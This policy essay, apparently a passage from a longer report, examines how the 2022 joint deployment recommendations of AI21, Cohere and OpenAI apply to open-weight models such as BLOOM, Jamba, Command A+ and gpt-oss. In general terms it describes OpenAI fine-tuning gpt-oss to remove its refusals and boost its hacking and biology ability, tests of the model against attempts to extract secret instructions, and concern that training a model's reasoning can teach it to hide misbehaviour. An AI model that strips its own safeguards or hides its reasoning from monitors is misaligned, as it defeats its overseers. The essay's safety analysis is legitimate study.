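| Publish usage rules | They become a licence term, if the developer includes them at all | The developer, in court, and sites that host the download |
| Enforce the rules | Rate limits, application review and monitoring largely disappear, and filters become optional | Companies that run the model for others |
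| Test and improve the model | Survives and matters more, because the developer can't recall copies | The developer before release, anyone afterwards |
| Document weaknesses | Survives, but corrections may not reach people with old copies | The developer and outside testers |
| Build diverse teams and seek broad input | Survives, and outsiders can adapt the model themselves | The developer and users |
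| Publish lessons | Survives, but the developer sees little of the misuse | The developer, hosting companies and researchers |
| Treat workers with respect | No change | The developer and its vendors |

Enforcing a licence is slow because the developer has to learn that someone is sending spam, show that its model wrote the spam, find out who is responsible, and sue. An API provider can skip most of this and close the account. Companies with legal departments won't build a product that a model's licence forbids, but scammers are unlikely to care, so licence terms mainly restrain the people least likely to cause harm.

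Rate limits, application review and monitoring all require someone to control access to the model. A developer gives up that control when it lets people download the weights. But some people use open models through a company that runs them on its own computers, and that company can cap, filter and log requests much as OpenAI does. In May 2022, Liang and colleagues described another option, in which the developer keeps the weights in a computing environment it controls and lets researchers work on them there. The developer keeps its oversight and researchers can do experiments that an API doesn't allow, but this doesn't help a business that wants to run the model on its own machines.

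Testing before release matters more for open models because it is nearly the developer's last chance to act. An API provider that misses a fault can later fix it for every customer at once, but copies of an open model keep the fault until their owners replace them. The developer also has more to test, since people can retrain an open model to remove its refusals.

Old copies cause a similar problem for documentation. Liang and colleagues wanted users to be able to report a model's faults publicly, as programmers report software bugs, and wanted developers to notify all users when they update or withdraw a model. Public reporting is easy with open weights, but notifying all users is difficult when the developer doesn't know who they are.

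A developer also learns less about how people use a model it doesn't run, which makes it harder to publish lessons about misuse. According to Stanford CRFM, AI21 named only one source of usage data for training in its answers for the 2025 transparency index, its own writing assistant Wordtune.

### Three releases from 2022

Meta released OPT-175B, the largest model in its series, a few weeks before the joint statement, so the release was not a response to it. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. This was a kind of application review, but Meta judged the applicant instead of a product, and did so only once. Liang and colleagues imagined three groups of people who might get access: trusted colleagues, approved applicants and the general public. They considered the second group particularly important. A request form can keep out casual troublemakers, but every approved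 researcher then holds a copy that might leak, as the weights of Stable Diffusion did in 2022.

Meta also published a logbook of the training process, which goes beyond the joint statement's recommendation to document a model's weaknesses and give safety advice.

BigScience released BLOOM to everyone in July 2022 under a licence that bans a list of uses and requires anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to impose the same bans. BLOOM therefore follows the first recommendation about as well as an open model can. BigScience mostly could not follow the second, because it had no accounts to monitor or close. The joint statement was several weeks old by then, but there is no sign that BigScience referred to it.

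The recommendations barely address the kind of trouble GPT-4chan caused. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, built GPT-4chan from GPT-J, a model that EleutherAI had put online for anyone to download. He trained it further on more than three million threads from "Politically Incorrect", a board on the forum 4chan that is full of racist and sexist posts. He then had it write more than 30,000 posts on 4chan without revealing that they came from a bot, and later called the project a prank.

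The advice on usage rules is about a provider and its customers. Kilcher both developed and used GPT-4chan, so he would have been writing rules for himself. EleutherAI could not take its own model back. Hugging Face, which hosted GPT-4chan's weights, blocked further downloads. That made the model harder to get but could not affect existing copies.

The other available sanction was public criticism. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July 2022. The statement said that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic text, for instance to detect such text, but criticised how Kilcher had used his model. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, signed it.

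The condemnation also said that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying these models responsibly. It did not mention the joint statement, although both appeared in June, Liang had supplied a supporting quotation for the statement, and Gomez ran one of the companies behind it. The statement was very new and was presented as a first step, so the omission may have been an oversight. But the condemnation was an obvious place for the statement's supporters to cite it if they regarded it as a norm for open models. Kilcher doesn't seem to have mentioned the statement either.

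### The signatories' own open models

In June 2022 all three signatories offered their main language models only through an API. By late 2026 each had released at least one model under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work without prohibiting any particular use.

| Release | Licence | Limits on use | Documentation and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21: first Jamba (2024) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Mostly capability tests |
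| AI21: Jamba 1.5 and 1.6 (2024–2025) | Jamba Open Model License | AI21's acceptable use policy, and a paid licence for large companies | Capability tests, a general account of risks, and risk tests for 1.6 |
| AI21: Jamba2 Mini (January 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | No training data sources found |
| Cohere: first Aya model (2024) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Research paper with tests for toxicity and bias |
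| Cohere: later Aya models, Command R and Command A (2024–2025) | Non-commercial | Cohere Labs' acceptable use policy | Varies by model |
| OpenAI: gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | A duty to obey the law | Detailed safety tests, including on modified versions |
| Cohere: Command A+ (May 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None for downloaded copies | Capability tests, with no section on weaknesses in the model card |

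AI21 has changed its approach twice. It released the first Jamba under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to WordDisk's *Jamba (language model)*, and then wrote its own licence. The *Jamba Open Model License Agreement* requires users to follow the law and a separate acceptable use policy, an approach close to BigScience's. It also protects the brand by requiring anyone who distributes a model built with Jamba to begin that model's name with "Jamba".

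The custom licence also had a commercial purpose. Ori Goshen, AI21's co-chief executive, told CTech that companies with revenues over $50 million would have to buy a licence to run the models on their own servers. He said companies with sensitive information preferred their own servers to a public cloud, and he expected private models to become a significant source of revenue. AI21 returned to Apache 2.0 for Jamba2 Mini, according to the European Open Source AI Index, and so gave up its contractual bans for that model.

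AI21 has acknowledged the risks of its open models in general terms. On the *AI21 Jamba 1.5 Mini* page in Microsoft's catalogue of cloud models, AI21 lists malicious use, accidental misuse and broader harm to society, and says it has measures in place to reduce them. A company that downloads the model would need to know which of those measures still work on its own servers.

Cohere's rules for its earlier open models were much more specific. The acceptable use policy of its research arm bans spam, phishing, fake reviews, harassment and passing off generated text as human writing. Users also may not infer sensitive information about people without legal authority or consent. These rules cover most of the harms in the joint statement. The policy also bans generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, a rule that protects Cohere's business more than the public.

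With Command A+, Cohere dropped both the safety rules and the commercial rules for people who download the model. According to the model's documentation, they receive it under Apache 2.0, while Cohere's usage policy applies to customers with a commercial agreement. Only those customers therefore promise not to use the model for spam.

Cohere has also published little testing of Command A+. Its *Introducing Command A+* (2026), which calls the model the company's most powerful language model yet, gives results for reasoning, programming, translation and office work, but none for safety. Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, the model card for a compressed version, explains in detail how to install and run the model but has no section on weaknesses, bias or safety tests. That version alone was downloaded 86,408 times in a month.

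Cohere says it filtered Command A+'s training data for toxic or harmful content, and it lists a public summary of that data under the EU's AI Act. It may have run safety tests privately, but it has published less about toxic output from Command A+ than it did about its first commercial models. In 2021, it told customers how often those models produced toxic text.

The difference between open weights and commercial access is also smaller at Cohere than it was in 2022. According to Cohere's documentation, most of its customers now run its models in their own environments, where Cohere can't see what they type, so it has given up much of its ability to monitor paying customers too.

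Cohere has continued to release open models, including *North Mini Code*, its first open-source model for programming agents, which carry out software tasks in several steps. Insecure code, which the joint statement gives as an example of a weakness to document, is an obvious concern for such a model.

Cohere has also warned about other developers' open models. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* says that untrusted models can leak data even when a company runs them on its own machines. The joint statement asks for safety lessons of this kind. The warning also helps Cohere's marketing, since Cohere sells to companies that worry about their data.

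By 2026, all three companies had released models without the specific bans they had recommended. The practical loss is probably small, because such bans are hard to enforce. A familiar licence also makes a model easier for honest developers to adopt. But publishing rules was the easiest recommendation to apply to open weights, and BigScience had shown how in 2022.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss and the seven recommendations

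OpenAI published more about the safety of gpt-oss than Cohere did about Command A+, so gpt-oss is the best case for going through all the recommendations. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August 2025. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end processor, while the smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* promises developers "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". The more cautious *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It also warns that some developers will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's own services. The promise is therefore reasonable for the unmodified models, but it doesn't cover retrained versions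 or the protections that OpenAI's services add.

#### Usage rules and enforcement

The usage policy for gpt-oss has two sentences. The first describes OpenAI's aims, and in the second, users "agree to comply with all applicable law" (OpenAI, *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*). The policy doesn't ban specific uses or list fields that need extra scrutiny, though OpenAI recommended doing both in 2022. The political message generator discussed earlier would break OpenAI's rules for API customers, but its developer could run it on gpt-oss wherever targeted campaign emails are legal, as long as the model would write them.

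Most enforcement is impossible when people host the models themselves. OpenAI explains on its help page for gpt-oss that its rate limits don't apply to these copies and that it doesn't receive the data people send to them. It has a form for reporting content that breaks its policies, but if someone reported a scam written with a self-hosted copy, OpenAI would have no account to close.

OpenAI has instead tried to help others filter content. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that judge whether a message breaks a written policy. The developer supplies the policy, so a forum for teenagers and a forum for doctors can set different rules without building a new filter. Both can run the models on their own computers. The models are a useful substitute for the provider's content filtering only when developers choose to use them.

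A company that runs gpt-oss for others can also set limits by giving the model standing instructions, but the models are fairly weak at following them. In one test, the operator told the model not to say a phrase unless a secret condition was met, and a user then tried to get it to say the phrase. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a model that OpenAI runs itself. OpenAI notes that developers can train the open models further to resist such attacks. An API customer can leave that work to OpenAI.

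#### Tests on deliberately modified versions

Before release, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training text and trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. The models did roughly as well as o4-mini on its standard safety tests, and often better on a harder set of realistic conversations. However, in the conversations about non-violent illegal activity, the larger model gave a safe answer only 69% of the time, compared with 66% for o4-mini.

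Such figures describe only the model that OpenAI released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that testing only the released version was the main flaw in how developers had judged earlier open releases, because an attacker can modify a model before using it. They therefore modified the larger gpt-oss model themselves, assuming an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

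Researchers trained a language model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. This is strong evidence that refusal training offers little protection against a skilled person who has the weights.

They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, two of the three areas of severe harm that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model stayed below the company's "High" level in both. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives inexperienced people meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Overall, the modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below "High". On biology, it was similar to or slightly better than the best open models of the time. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the dangerous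 abilities already freely available but would not advance them much.

If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated what gpt-oss added, since the researchers hadn't modified those models in the same way. But the argument gets easier to make with every release, because each developer can say that its model adds little to the previous open one, even as the abilities available to everyone keep growing. The result also reflects the methods and data OpenAI had in 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better ones.

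OpenAI also did not test the modified versions for spam, fraud or astroturfing, the kinds of misuse named in the joint statement. It built these versions for biology and hacking, but a model that has stopped refusing would presumably help with these other kinds of misuse too. OpenAI could reasonably put the most severe harms first, but its own misuse reports suggest that scams and propaganda are much more common.

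Wallace and colleagues also found discouraging evidence about filtering training text. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without that cut. Removing the material entirely might do more than this mild measure, but the result shows that a developer can't assume its filtering has worked without testing the finished model.

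Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, which evaluates AI systems; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, an independent expert. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper, some unpublished details and an hour of questions with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. An hour is short, and OpenAI made the final decision, but this still went further than the joint statement, which contains no recommendation for outside review.

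#### Documentation, outside input, lessons and labour

The gpt-oss model card comes close to the useful record of weaknesses described earlier, because it gives error rates, the tests behind them and some advice. Without web access, the larger model wrongly answered 78% of about 4,000 short factual questions, and the smaller one 91%. OpenAI explains that smaller models know less and that letting a model look things up reduces these errors. A developer can tell from this that the models need a search tool before they answer customers' factual questions.

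In the card, OpenAI also warns developers not to show users the model's intermediate reasoning without filtering or summarizing it. OpenAI chose not to train that reasoning to look acceptable, because such training can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. The reasoning can therefore contain false or offensive text, but developers can use it to monitor the model.

OpenAI says it developed the models with feedback from the open-source community. It also tested them on general knowledge in 14 languages, which gives some idea of which speakers they serve poorly. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 86% of the questions correctly in Spanish and 62% in Yoruba. In the joint statement, the companies hoped that diverse teams and outside input would help with such gaps. Open weights offer another remedy, since Yoruba speakers can retrain the model without asking OpenAI.

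Wallace and colleagues' paper is a published lesson, and other developers can copy its approach. The researchers described their training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI will find it harder to publish lessons about misuse that has occurred since gpt-oss was released, because its misuse reports rely heavily on activity it sees in its own customers' accounts.

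The advice on labour applies equally to models with open weights. People write and label the training data before the release, so OpenAI owes them the same treatment however it distributes the model.

### Whether the statement favours companies that sell access

A critic of the joint statement could object to its advice on enforcement. Rate limits, approval of applications and monitoring all work best when the provider runs the model, and filters are hard to remove only when it does. A developer that releases its weights could follow all the other advice and still fall short on enforcement, while the three companies were already using such tools. The timing also suited the companies, because they were selling access to their models when Meta had just offered researchers a similar one, about the size of GPT-3, for free and BigScience was about to offer one to everybody.

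The statement also omits what open developers did better. EleutherAI published its training data and Meta published its training logbook, but the signatories recommended neither practice. Readers could easily conclude that a responsible developer keeps control of its model. That conclusion would favor the three companies, which sold controlled access to their models.

In the statement's defence, the companies never advised against publishing weights or asked governments to restrict it, and they explicitly hoped to help developers who did publish them. Their list of enforcement tools ends with "other mitigations", which could include a licence like BLOOM's or a request form like Meta's. People who advise from experience naturally describe the tools they know. Rate limits don't work on a downloaded model, whoever writes the recommendations, and omitting such limits for balance would only have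 made the advice worse for API providers.

The companies' later conduct supports this defence to some extent. McLauchlan (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reports on a letter in favour of open-weight models that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared in July 2026. Cohere and OpenAI signed it, as did Google and Microsoft, which had supported the joint statement. Anthropic, another supporter, was the one major exception. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that the people who use the technology need to control it, since otherwise it is "just another piece of tech oligarchy control".

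That is hard to reconcile with a lasting hostility to open weights. But it doesn't establish what the companies wanted in 2022, because their businesses have changed too. Cohere used to charge for text by the character, and now mainly serves businesses with a workplace product called North. A company can give a model away and still earn money from a product built around it. Frosst has said that Cohere publishes weights partly to get its models into consumers' hands.

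The statement is neutral on whether to release weights, but it offers little help to developers who do. It doesn't suggest putting usage rules in a licence, testing modified versions or advising the companies that host a model. The companies' limited experience or their commercial interests could explain these gaps, and the public evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

### Partnership on AI's guidance for different kinds of release

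Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which was open for public comment until January 2024, contains 22 guidelines, which vary by model and type of release. A developer places its model at one of three levels, from specialised to "frontier" (the most capable), and chooses one of four kinds of release: closed development, research, restricted or open. The Partnership's website then lists the recommended practices for that combination. The list is generally longer for more capable and more widely available models.

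The guidance covers much the same ground as the joint statement, including safeguards against unsafe uses, internal testing, documentation for developers and the treatment of data workers. It adds outside evaluation before release, incident reporting, and criteria for retiring a model. Retirement depends on the kind of release, because an API provider can switch a model off, while a developer that has released the weights can only stop distributing them.

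All 22 guidelines apply to the restricted release of frontier models, although the general rule would suggest the longest list for their open release. The Partnership recommends that developers release frontier models in stages, restricting access until they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. In May 2022, Liang and colleagues had similarly proposed that a developer widen access only after some time for analysis and after the model had passed a safety standard.

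The Partnership therefore takes a position on open releases, a question the joint statement left unsettled. It accepts them and offers guidelines for them, but advises against releasing the most capable models openly at first. This guidance is more useful than the joint statement to developers who release model weights, though it is also more demanding.

OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss fits this approach fairly well, since it published the weights only after testing modified versions and finding them less capable overall than o3. But OpenAI decided for itself which tests were adequate. The guidance has the same weakness, because it lets developers categorize their own models, and a developer that wants to publish the weights has a reason to pick a lower category.
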